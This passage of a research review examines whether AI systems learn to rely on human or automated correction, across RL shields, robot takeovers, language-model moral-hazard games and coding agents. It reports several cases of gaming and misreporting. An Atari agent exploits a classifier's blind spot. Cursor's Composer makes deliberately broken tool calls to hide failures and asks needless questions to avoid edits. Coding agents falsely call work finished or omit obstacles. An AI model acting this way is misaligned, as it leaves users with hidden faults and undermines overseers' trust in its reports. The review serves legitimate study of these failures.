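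They also trained more cautious agents, which earned nothing for cutting off their opponents. Here too, training behind a shield led to more collisions once the shield was removed. These agents had less to gain from taking risks, and adding the penalty to the strict shield cut their collisions considerably. Both suggest that missing experience was the larger problem for them. The results for both kinds of agent have no error bars across training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

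### How a shield differs from a person

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. A shield checks every move against the same threshold and acts before anything goes wrong, but the participants tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. A single bad action was a poor predictor of a takeover. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and about 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

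These differences could make reliance more or less likely. A person who reacts late lets the robot see more of the trouble it has caused, which reduces the problem of missing experience. But the robot has also made more mistakes by then, and they may all be credited for the success if the person then finishes the task.

The choice of simulated supervisor can change which training method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their success under real supervision from four people. A simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking, while one that reacted to individual bad actions, as a shield does, produced a ranking that matched less well. Even the better simulated supervisor was poor at predicting individual takeovers, and only 17.5% of its predicted takeovers were correct.

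### People blocking moves in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues used a human supervisor, at least for the first few hours of training. Their agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or in Space Invaders, where a catastrophe meant shooting their own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame without supervision to 0.0001 with it.

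The penalty for blocked moves gave these agents little reason to rely on the blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, it was larger than anything they could earn in an episode. The researchers also trained agents that kept the penalty but lost the protection after the person's shift ended, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes either. In Pong, dangerous choices therefore persisted with and without blocking, which supports the explanation that the agent kept forgetting the danger. The comparison is imperfect because a person had protected both kinds of agent at the start.

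The Road Runner agent did find a way to exploit gaps in supervision. By dying at the right moment, it could replay the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The classifier that had replaced the person blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the classifier failed to detect the danger, and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training labels and then retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Exploiting a supervisor's mistakes differs from relying on the supervisor, because a reliant agent benefits when the supervisor steps in.

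The method scaled badly. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time it needs by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But the safer an agent already is, the longer a person has to watch it to learn how it fails. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, it attempted only about one in every 100,000 observations. Starting with such an agent, a person would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimate at least a year.

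### Robots that learn from takeovers

Recent work shows that human rescues can cause mistakes to get too much credit on physical robots as well as in simulators. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot arm that earns reward only when it finishes a task. HIL-SERL, an established training method, passes the reward for success back through the whole episode, so even a bad grasp that a person had to correct gets credit.

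The researchers' alternative, PACT, looks for the robot's mistake in the period before the person takes over. A model trained on 20 demonstrations per task estimates the robot's progress and marks the stretch where that estimate drops. PACT then compares the learned values of the robot's action and the person's action at the moment of takeover. If the robot's action has the higher value, PACT subtracts the difference from the values it assigns to the marked stretch, with the largest reductions toward the end of the stretch.

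On five tasks with a real robot, the average success rate rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On the hardest task, assembly, success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. PACT also trains the robot directly to copy the person's corrections, so fixing the credit may not account for the whole gain. The results also don't show that robots trained with HIL-SERL had learned to seek takeovers, because a robot that learns slowly can need more help for many other reasons.

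*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that fewer interventions aren't an improvement if failures increase. It also counts an episode as assisted if a person intervened at any point, even if the robot finished the task itself. PACT's results pass the first check, since success rose while interventions fell.

Teegavarapu and colleagues come closest to reproducing the driving result. Their method gives the robot a bonus when a person takes over, because even imperfect corrections point toward useful actions. This could easily reward mistakes. Without discounting, a bonus of 0.1 per step during a 20-step takeover could add 2 to the value of the mistake that caused it, while finishing the task might give a reward of only 1.

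To prevent this, the method keeps two value estimates. The first counts only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of later steps from the first, so the step before a takeover gains nothing from the bonus. In simulated robot tasks, using two estimates worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single estimate, success fell as the bonus grew. In a simple navigation task on a 20-by-20 grid, also with a single estimate, the researchers could see the bonus spread to the states before each takeover, and the agent got stuck instead of reaching its goal.

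As in the driving study, takeovers raised the value of the actions before them, and the policy got worse. But these tests used a simulated supervisor and measured the robot's success, not how often it provoked a takeover.

Human help can also make a robot's estimates more realistic. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to wipe writing off a board. Without human data, its value estimates were too high when the board was only partly clean. Training on human recoveries lowered the estimates, because the recoveries included half-finished and nearly failed attempts that the robot rarely produced by itself. The comparison uses a single recorded attempt, so it is only an illustration.

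### Did the system use the help, or never see the danger?

A system may fail without help because training taught it to rely on help, or because the help kept it from learning about the danger. The delivery robot could choose the fast route because rescued trips scored well, or because its records contained too few failures to show the risk.

One way to separate the explanations is to change only the penalty for each rescue. If the robot becomes more careful while seeing the same dangers and rescues, missing experience can't explain the change. The driving experiment comes close to this. A person was there to take over in both conditions, but the agent penalized for interventions learned to drive, while the agent without the penalty headed for the edge. However, the two agents soon got into different situations, so their experience was no longer the same. The penalty in Snake is harder to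 interpret because it both lowers the reward for a blocked path and gives the agent information that the path is dangerous.

The opposite approach leaves the help unchanged and supplies the missing experience. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* does this by generating artificial near-collisions, using the filter to find a safe action in each, and training the policy to copy it, so no agent has to enter the dangerous situation. It also uses implicit Q-learning, which doesn't credit unsafe proposals with the results of the filter's corrections. On its own, implicit Q-learning had already avoided most of the collisions that occurred with soft actor-critic. Adding the near-collision examples resulted in no collisions in 1,800 test episodes in which agents sensed only their surroundings.

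This suggests that misplaced credit caused most of the collisions and missing experience caused some of the rest. The experiment does not fully separate the two causes, because implicit Q-learning also trains the policy on the filter's safe actions, which provides some of the missing experience.

Experiments that keep the safety filter on throughout can't show whether a system has learned to rely on it. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, simulated cars trained with a reliable filter committed no safety violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered cars. The unfiltered cars committed violations early in training but learned to avoid most of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the filtered cars learned to do the same.

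A more decisive experiment would train four groups of agents in a simulator, with and without rescues, and with and without extra practice in dangerous situations. If the rescued agents took more risks than the others only when they lacked the practice, missing experience would be the likely cause. If they took more risks even with the practice, that would be good evidence of learned reliance. The Snake experiments already include agents trained with and without rescues, so they would mainly need practice games that start close to the other snake and enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

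## Do language models take less care when others bear the cost?

Some language models do, at least when the prompt states what the model gives up by taking care and who benefits. Most of the experiments measure how models respond to such prompts, and only one involves learning similar to that in the driving and Snake results. In nearly all of them, the party at risk is another language model, a script or an invented character, not a real person.

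### Paying to protect a partner

The most detailed evidence comes from the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, a text game introduced in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026). It usually has two agents, both language models. Each agent picks from a list of options whose values it can see, but one option is secretly unsafe. Suppose option A is worth 13 and option C is worth 8. If A is unsafe, the agent should pick C, but only its partner can find out whether A is unsafe.

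First, each agent either earns 0.35 by answering an easy question about its own list or pays to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe. An agent that paid for this check can then post a warning. Finally, each agent picks an option. An agent earns 0.15 for picking its most valuable safe option, and if both agents do so, each earns another 0.50.

In the standard game a check costs 0.10. If agents always pass on what they learn and always heed warnings, an agent's own reward is:

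| | Partner checks | Partner doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent doesn't check | 0.50 | 0.35 |

An agent that checks gains 0.05 if its partner also checks and loses 0.45 otherwise. A self-interested agent should therefore check only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will.

When the price of checking is above 0.15, an agent earns more by not checking, whatever its partner does. But until the price reaches 0.30, both agents are better off if both check than if neither does. Moral hazard should appear between these two prices, where the agent's interest conflicts with the pair's.

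| Cost of a check | GPT-5.6 Sol checks | Claude Opus 4.8 checks | Fable 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 55.6% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both checked noticeably less once the penalty for checking passed 0.15, as moral hazard predicts. But at 0.20 and 0.25, where a purely self-interested agent would never check, Sol still checked about four times in five. Its checking fell most steeply above 0.30, where the pair earns more if neither agent checks. Skipping the check at 0.40 isn't offloading, because checking loses more reward than it saves. Almost all of Sol's final choices at 0.40 were unsafe, but the game deducts nothing for an unsafe choice beyond the lost reward.

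The results for other models are harder to interpret. Anthropic's Fable 5 rarely checked once a check cost 0.15, but its pairs never succeeded, even when checks were free. Muse Spark 1.1, another commercial model, checked 76.7% of the time when checks were free and 3.3% of the time when they cost 0.40. Over the same range, the share of its agents that gave every answer in the required format fell from 72.2% to 3.3%, so it may have been failing to answer properly rather than avoiding the cost.

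Checking is riskier in larger groups, because nobody earns the 0.50 unless everyone chooses correctly. If agents decide independently, one in a group of ten would have to be about 98.8% sure that each of the others will choose correctly for checking to be worth the risk. Opus checked 90.0% of the time in pairs but only 14.7% of the time in groups of ten, while Sol's rate fell from 100% to 96.0%.

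Malenfant also tested whether agents check more when others can see who wrote each warning. Across thirteen open-weight models, showing the author lowered the rate of checking by an average of only 0.17 percentage points. However, authorship didn't affect anyone's reward, so showing it gave the models nothing more to gain from checking. Ten of the thirteen also never succeeded as a team, with or without authors shown.

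### A partner that always checks

In the full game, a model may skip the check because it doubts its partner. To remove that doubt, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always checked and always used warnings correctly. The team then succeeded if and only if the model checked.

Malenfant also varied α, the model's share of the team reward, which was worth 1 to the pair in total. If a check costs k, the model earns 0.15 + α − k by checking and 0.15 + 0.35 by answering its own question, so checking pays only when

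α > 0.35 + k

At a price of 0.10, the model gains from checking only if it receives more than 45% of the team reward. The pair gains in every case, because the check brings in a reward of 1 and costs at most 0.75, including the 0.35 that the model gives up.

| Model | Checks when checking doesn't pay the model | Checks when it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 99.4% |
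| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100.0% |

Each figure in the first column covers 1,395 decisions. Sol and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra never checked when doing so would lower their own payoff. Sol switched at almost exactly the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013, and Nemotron's average error was 0.024. This is moral hazard, because the pair would have gained from every check they skipped. But Malenfant had shown the models the payoffs and instructed them to maximise their own, so they were also following instructions. They might protect a partner without that instruction.

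Fable 5 almost always checked anyway. Misunderstanding the payoffs can't explain this, because it answered all 1,005 questions about them correctly. In one explanation, it wrote that not checking would earn it 0.05 more, and added, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its choice.

Opus's behaviour was less consistent. When checking would have lowered its payoff by just 0.05, it checked in 14.8% of decisions, but it checked more often when it stood to lose more. Malenfant found that, in its explanations for those cases, Opus often put the partner's safety above its own payoff.

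Fable's results in the two versions of the game seem to conflict, since in the full game it had nearly stopped checking at a price of 0.15. This may be because the scripted version made the harm certain, while in the full game the harm depended on what both agents did later. Malenfant didn't test this explanation.

### A shortcut that replaced checking

So far, the models had not learned from playing. In another experiment, Malenfant let them improve their prompts using GEPA, a method in which a model reviews the records and scores of its earlier rounds and rewrites its own prompt, while its weights stay the same. The score was the average reward in the game, so a success counted equally whether or not it had depended on a warning.

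With its new prompts, Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Muse had found that the unsafe option was always the most valuable one, which the rules didn't mention. In three separate runs, it arrived at the same rule of treating the most valuable option as unsafe and picking the next one. Agents that followed this rule didn't need warnings, so they could skip the check and collect the 0.35.

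Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed how an option's value related to its safety. Team success fell to 12.5% when the two were unrelated, and to 0% when the least valuable option was always the unsafe one. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89.1% of rounds in the first version and 100% in the second.

The 0% overstates the danger, because the second-most-valuable option is safe in that version. An agent that picks it misses the best choice but comes to no harm. The original prompt's 100% also overstates the success, because the most valuable option is always safe there and nobody needs a warning. The version without a pattern is a better guide to the danger. There, a simple program following the same rule as Muse made unsafe choices about 27% of the time.

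This case resembles learned reliance more closely than the price experiments do. In those, the model responds to a stated price, and lowering the price brings the checks back. Here, optimisation changed the policy, although the change was stored in the prompt and would disappear with it. The score measured only whether outcomes were good, so checking didn't raise it while the pattern held. When the pattern ended, the policy still didn't check. If a reviewer who caught every unsafe choice had replaced the pattern, the same thing would have happened as with the delivery robot.

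Muse relied on a regularity in the task. No reviewer was there to correct its mistakes, and it made none while the regularity lasted. The experiment shows that outcome-based optimisation can remove a language model's precautions when something else makes them unnecessary, but it doesn't show that having people correct its mistakes has the same effect.

Optimisation did not always remove the precautions, either. Opus also reached 100% success with each of its three new prompts. With two of them, it almost never checked, and they failed in the same way as Muse's when the pattern changed. With the third, it checked every time, and its success stayed at 100% after the change.

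Malenfant also designed an optimisation method, CREDIT, to preserve checking. It trains on sets of rounds that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can succeed in all of them. It then replays each round without the check and gives extra credit if the check improved the result. With all three prompts that Muse produced this way, it checked every time and succeeded in every round of all three versions of the game.

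Because CREDIT changes both the examples and the scoring, the comparison can't show which change restored the checks. The new policy was also rigid. Muse kept checking even where the most valuable option was always safe and only 7.3% of its checks were worth making.

### Less effort, or agreement with the group?

People often put in less effort when they work in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) looked for something similar in language models by telling them that others would check their work.

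The task was to find an identifier by following three linked facts through irrelevant log entries. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. Shehata and Li placed the task in texts from three benchmarks: GAIA (questions for AI assistants), SWE-bench (software problems) and Multi-Challenge (conversations). They used these texts only as background and didn't score the original tasks.

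The researchers then told the model that up to five named AI auditors would evaluate its answer and correct any errors. When they named two or more, they also told it that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong identifier. The auditors didn't exist. The study covered 22,500 answers, using 100 texts from each benchmark, 25 line-ups of auditors and three models.

A single auditor with no stated opinion made little difference. Accuracy changed by at most 0.04 in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. On SWE-bench texts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite of loafing and became better at pointing out the wrong identifier. Its average score for doing so rose from 4.09 to 4.88 out of 5.

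The large drops in accuracy came when the auditors supposedly agreed on the wrong answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy on SWE-bench texts was 1.00 with no auditors, 0.97 with one and 0.23 with two. With two, it adopted the wrong identifier in 74% of its answers. Gemini's accuracy on GAIA texts fell from 0.97 without auditors to 0.59. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy hardly changed on any of the benchmarks.

This looks more like conformity than reduced effort. A model that expected others to catch its mistakes should already have become careless with one auditor, whose job was to correct errors. Shehata and Li also attribute the drop to the announced agreement rather than the auditors' presence, although they call the result "cognitive loafing". On SWE-bench texts, GPT-5.4 often cited the facts that led to the right identifier and then gave the wrong one. However, its average score for citing evidence fell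 from 4.94 without auditors to 3.40 with two, so it may also have done somewhat less work.

However, that score is an unreliable measure of effort. On GAIA texts without auditors, GPT-5.4 answered everything correctly but scored 1.07 for evidence, because it had found the identifier without writing down how.

The design also doesn't separate the effect of adding auditors from the effect of their agreement, because every group of two or more had agreed on the wrong answer. If larger groups caused loafing, accuracy should have kept falling as the group grew, but GPT-5.4's accuracy on SWE-bench texts recovered to 0.37 with five auditors. That recovery isn't conclusive, because the mix of models named as auditors changed too. A cleaner comparison would include groups of auditors who had expressed no opinion.

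The one exception to the single-auditor result was GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge texts, where its accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.25 when Shehata and Li announced an auditor. It adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of those answers, so conformity can't explain most of the drop. Reduced effort might explain it, but the background texts were conversations, and the model may have responded to the conversation instead of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 52% right on these texts without any auditors, and half its answers didn't engage with the wrong identifier, which suggests that the background itself caused errors.

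### The missing test with a human reviewer

A more direct experiment would give a model the same job with and without a notice that an engineer will review the result, and count its errors and precautions before any review. A brief search of preprints turned up no such experiment, though one may exist.

Telling a model that its work will be reviewed could make it take less care, because someone will fix its mistakes, or more care, because someone will judge its work. Shehata and Li's auditors were supposed to both fix mistakes and judge the work, so the changes with one auditor may have been small because the two effects cancelled out. An experiment could separate these effects by comparing a reviewer who quietly repairs mistakes with one who only reports them.

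In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, choose between a safe payoff of 8 and a gamble that paid 9 if the other player also took it and 1 otherwise. The model gambled 61% of the time when playing for itself and 76% when its choice also affected a teammate. The teammate existed only in the prompt, so the prompt's wording would matter.

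That seems to show less caution with someone else's payoff, but small changes to the prompt altered the result. When the researchers renamed the options from "Stag" and "Hare" to "Option A" and "Option B", the model almost never gambled (1% of the time for itself and 3% for the pair). It gambled less for the pair than for itself when told that it was a man (56% against 79%) or a woman (18% against 63%). An experiment on human review would need to try many wordings to show much about how a model treats the people who check its work.

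## Do code assistants leave their mistakes to users and reviewers?

Code assistants leave people a lot of checking and repair work, but it is harder to show that training taught them to. The most direct evidence comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer twice learned to avoid bad scores by leaving difficult work undone. Studies of coding sessions and code review measure how much work people do after the assistant finishes, which depends on much more than training.

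### How users' reactions become rewards

Developers mostly train coding models in simulated projects, where software can run the model's code and score the result. A simulation can copy the computer closely, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor also trains on real sessions.

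Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, from users' sessions with the current version of its Composer model. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, uses them to update the model, and tests the new version for serious declines before releasing it. A full cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is updating.

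Cursor checked the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

If the reward uses reactions like these, a deleted edit or a complaint acts as a penalty for needing human intervention, which should train Composer to make fewer of the mistakes that users notice. The test results are consistent with this, but users would also complain less and keep more edits if Composer's mistakes had become harder to spot.

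### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are short requests in a fixed format. A call in the wrong format is invalid and does nothing. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls, and Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Because the example was discarded, the failure never lowered the reward.

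A model can learn to make broken calls even when training leaves out every example of them. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. Its genuine attempts then average −0.4, so training with a basic policy gradient makes them less likely. Because the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to 1, the broken call becomes more likely. On an easier task with a 70% success rate, genuine attempts average 0.4 and the broken call becomes rarer. Broken calls therefore build up on the tasks that the model tends to fail.

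Deleting the delivery robot's rescued trips also hid its failures, but the supervisor decided which trips were deleted. Composer could itself remove a failure from the data by making a broken call. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as negative examples.

In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking again never became worse than editing. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change while monitoring the model and adjusted the reward to stabilise it. They write that the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen steeply.

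Composer was clearly offloading work if it asked a question it could have answered by reading one more file. The broken calls also left users with an unfinished task. In both cases, the reward did not account for the burden on the user.

Neither failure quite meets the test for learned reliance, because Composer didn't earn credit through anyone repairing its mistakes. It avoided mistakes by not doing the work. The diagnosis is also Cursor's own, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how much extra work users did. Still, they traced each behaviour to a specific scoring rule, which is much stronger evidence about training than a count of user complaints.

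Jackson and colleagues argue that tricks like these are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users object when their work doesn't get done. This only protects against behaviour that users or engineers notice. Cursor could see Composer's edits becoming rarer, but a subtle fault in code that users keep wouldn't be visible in the same way.

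### Repairs that come too late to count

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Many faults take longer to surface.

| What happens to a faulty edit | Likely effect on a reward based on the first hour |
|---|---|
| The user undoes it or complains | Lowers the reward |
| The user quietly fixes one line | Little or none, since most of the edit stays |
| A reviewer rewrites it the next day | None |
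| It causes a failure months later | None |

Suppose that 10% of an assistant's edits are faulty unless it runs a slow test, which would catch every fault. The assistant loses 20 points for a complaint and 1 point for the delay from running the test. If users notice every fault within the hour, the assistant loses an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 points per edit by skipping the test, so the test is worth running. If they notice only 40% of the faults in that time, it loses an average of 0.8 points by skipping the test, so training favours skipping it. The two choices score equally when users notice 50% of the faults within the hour.

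Better supervision makes this assistant more careful because the assistant loses points when it gets a complaint. The delivery robot earned points for rescued trips, so better supervision made it careless.

Suppose a reviewer fixes the other 60% of the faults the next day. Training has already used the first hour's reward, so the assistant would have learned the same thing if nobody had fixed them. Its carelessness therefore comes from the delay in the feedback, not from learned reliance on the reviewer. It would be learned reliance if the company waited a week and rewarded every change merged by then, because the reviewer's repair would turn a failure into a success.

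Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback will be rarer, but users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit, so the reward should reflect more of the faults. The longer wait also gives other people more time to repair the work before anyone scores it.

### Learning from what users change

Engineers who save both the assistant's draft and the corrected version can avoid counting a repair as the assistant's success. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train on such pairs.

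Take the payment system in which a reviewer rewrote four lines to fix refunds. Engineers can use the corrected code as a model answer and train the assistant to imitate it. They can also use the pair as a preference, which tells the assistant only that the corrected code is better than the draft. Finally, they can treat the size of the correction as a cost and train the assistant to reduce it. If y is the draft and y′ the corrected version, the cost is

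c = Δ<sub>edit</sub>(y, y′)

Misra and colleagues measure this by counting the small pieces of text someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other.

All three methods preserve the difference between the assistant's work and the person's, but they go wrong in different ways. Imitation treats the corrected version as a good answer, though a hurried user may fix only the worst part. Training on a preference for the corrected version assumes only that it is better than the original. A penalty based on the size of the edit ignores the effort of finding the fault, so a one-character fix that took two hours is penalized less than re-indenting the whole file. If the user misses the fault and changes nothing, the penalty is zero, the same as for perfect code.

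Misra and colleagues' theoretical results depend on an assumption about users that excludes such blind spots. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user who made request x and received y turns it into y′, and let π\* be the ideal policy. They assume that

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

If the ideal policy is nine times as likely to write the correct refund code as the faulty version, users must turn faulty code into correct code nine times as often as they turn correct code into faulty code. They must also have some chance of reaching the best answer from any draft. Neither condition holds if the code has a fault that no user ever notices.

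In two writing tasks with simulated users, Misra and colleagues trained a policy with each method and chose between the policies based on how much editing each needed. Across a range of settings, this worked better than using a single method.

A correction doesn't always mean the assistant was careless. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters in which software drafted a clinical note and a clinician edited it. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician added at least one thing that nothing in the software's input supported. The clinician might have seen a recent lab result or had an unrecorded conversation with the patient.

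Training a model to imitate such edits can teach it to make things up. Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits to hospital summaries, based on 5,821 real admissions. Training on all the edits brought the model's drafts closer to the clinicians' own summaries but added unsupported content. When the researchers removed edits that relied on missing information or reflected a clinician's personal style, the model kept much of the improvement and its drafts largely stuck to the patient's records.

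Code reviewers also know things that the assistant can't find in the files, such as what a customer asked for in a meeting. Counting all their corrections as the assistant's failures will overstate how much work the assistant could have saved them.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

Four maintainers of the open-source Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They judged whether they would merge each change as they would in their normal work, except that they ignored missing tests and couldn't run the project's automatic checks.

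Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough. The four maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Relative to that baseline, an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would be doing half as well as the people who wrote those changes. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests weren't fit to merge. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

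The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current agents may do much better. They also had only one attempt, while a human contributor could have revised the change after the maintainer's comments. The result shows that these agents left work for maintainers, but not that they couldn't have done it themselves.

Code assistants can leave cleanup to maintainers without having learned to rely on them. A model trained only on automatic tests gets full reward for an untidy change that passes. Maintainers then have to tidy it up, even if the training data included no repairs by maintainers.

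### Corrections during real sessions

SWE-chat (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of people working with coding agents. Its September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, whose developers chose to publish their logs. The researchers used a language model to classify the users' messages, after testing it against labels from human experts.

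In the sessions that used Anthropic's Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. In 4.5% of turns, they interrupted the agent while it was still working. Together, these responses followed 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

The low rate of questions is the opposite of Composer's problem, but it can also create work for users. They have to correct wrong guesses when an agent guesses instead of asking, and make every decision when it always asks, so counting questions alone can't show whether an agent is offloading.

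Baumann and colleagues also traced what happened to the agents' code, this time across all the agents in the data. Of all the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. People discarded about 30%, and the agents rewrote most of the rest themselves. Discarded code isn't necessarily faulty, since developers often try out an idea and drop it.

Code that users keep isn't necessarily sound. In the 41.1% of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. A security scanner found 0.47 new faults per 1,000 lines in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the committed code. The projects and tasks may also have differed,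 but the higher rate gives some reason to suspect less scrutiny.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed episodes without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. The study isn't independent of SWE-chat, which supplied 5,785 of the sessions.

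In 90.50% of the episodes, the only harm was that the developer wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting unsaved work. Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents are safe, because developers were stepping in before mistakes could spread.

Only 9.33% of episodes had an ending visible in the logs. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49%, the agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in 5.52%. These figures may overstate how much agents depend on people, because an episode counted only if the developer objected. Mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained would usually be missing.

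Tang and colleagues also had no record of fixes that developers made by hand and didn't mention in the chat. Neither study can show what share of mistakes were caught, because the logs don't show the mistakes that people missed, either.

### When the agent's report leaves out the problem

Users can more easily decide what to check if the agent accurately reports what it did. In 22.58% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the agent misreported its own work, typically by calling it finished or successful when it wasn't. For example, an agent might report that it had uploaded a file, and the next message would show that the upload had failed.

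Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share involving false reports grew. That share rose both for agents in code editors and for agents in command-line tools. The increase was statistically significant overall, but not within either group alone.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and apparent completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. This would fit the pattern, but they didn't compare models trained with different rewards. False reports made up a growing share of episodes, but they may not have become more common, since the number of episodes per message was falling.

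Newer models can still leave important problems out of their reports. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models failed to mention obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests. For instance, a model might not report that a missing file had blocked part of the work. The new models scored about the same as before on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

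When a code assistant doesn't report an obstacle, the omission can cause the user more trouble than the obstacle itself. If the assistant doesn't mention a missing file, a user who believes the work is complete may build on it for days and then have to find out where it went wrong, when they could have supplied the file in a minute.

OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can evidently mention obstacles when told to, so the problem isn't simply a lack of ability. This doesn't show how the habit arose, since either a reward for finished-looking reports or a preference for short answers could have produced it.

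### More changes for each reviewer

Once a developer accepts the assistant's work, it usually goes to a colleague for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged per month.

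The company reached its target after ten months. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, which suggests that reviewers were also paying less attention.

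The increase in the number of changes is enough to explain why the reviewers' load doubled. Each reviewer would have had twice as many changes to read even if the assistants had written perfect code.

He and colleagues also compared individual changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June announcement, changes the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. This suggests that AI-written changes took more of reviewers' time, although developers may have used AI for changes that were already harder to review.

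For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. The researchers use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that reviewers take on when a change arrives without an explanation, evidence that it works, or a person who will look after it.

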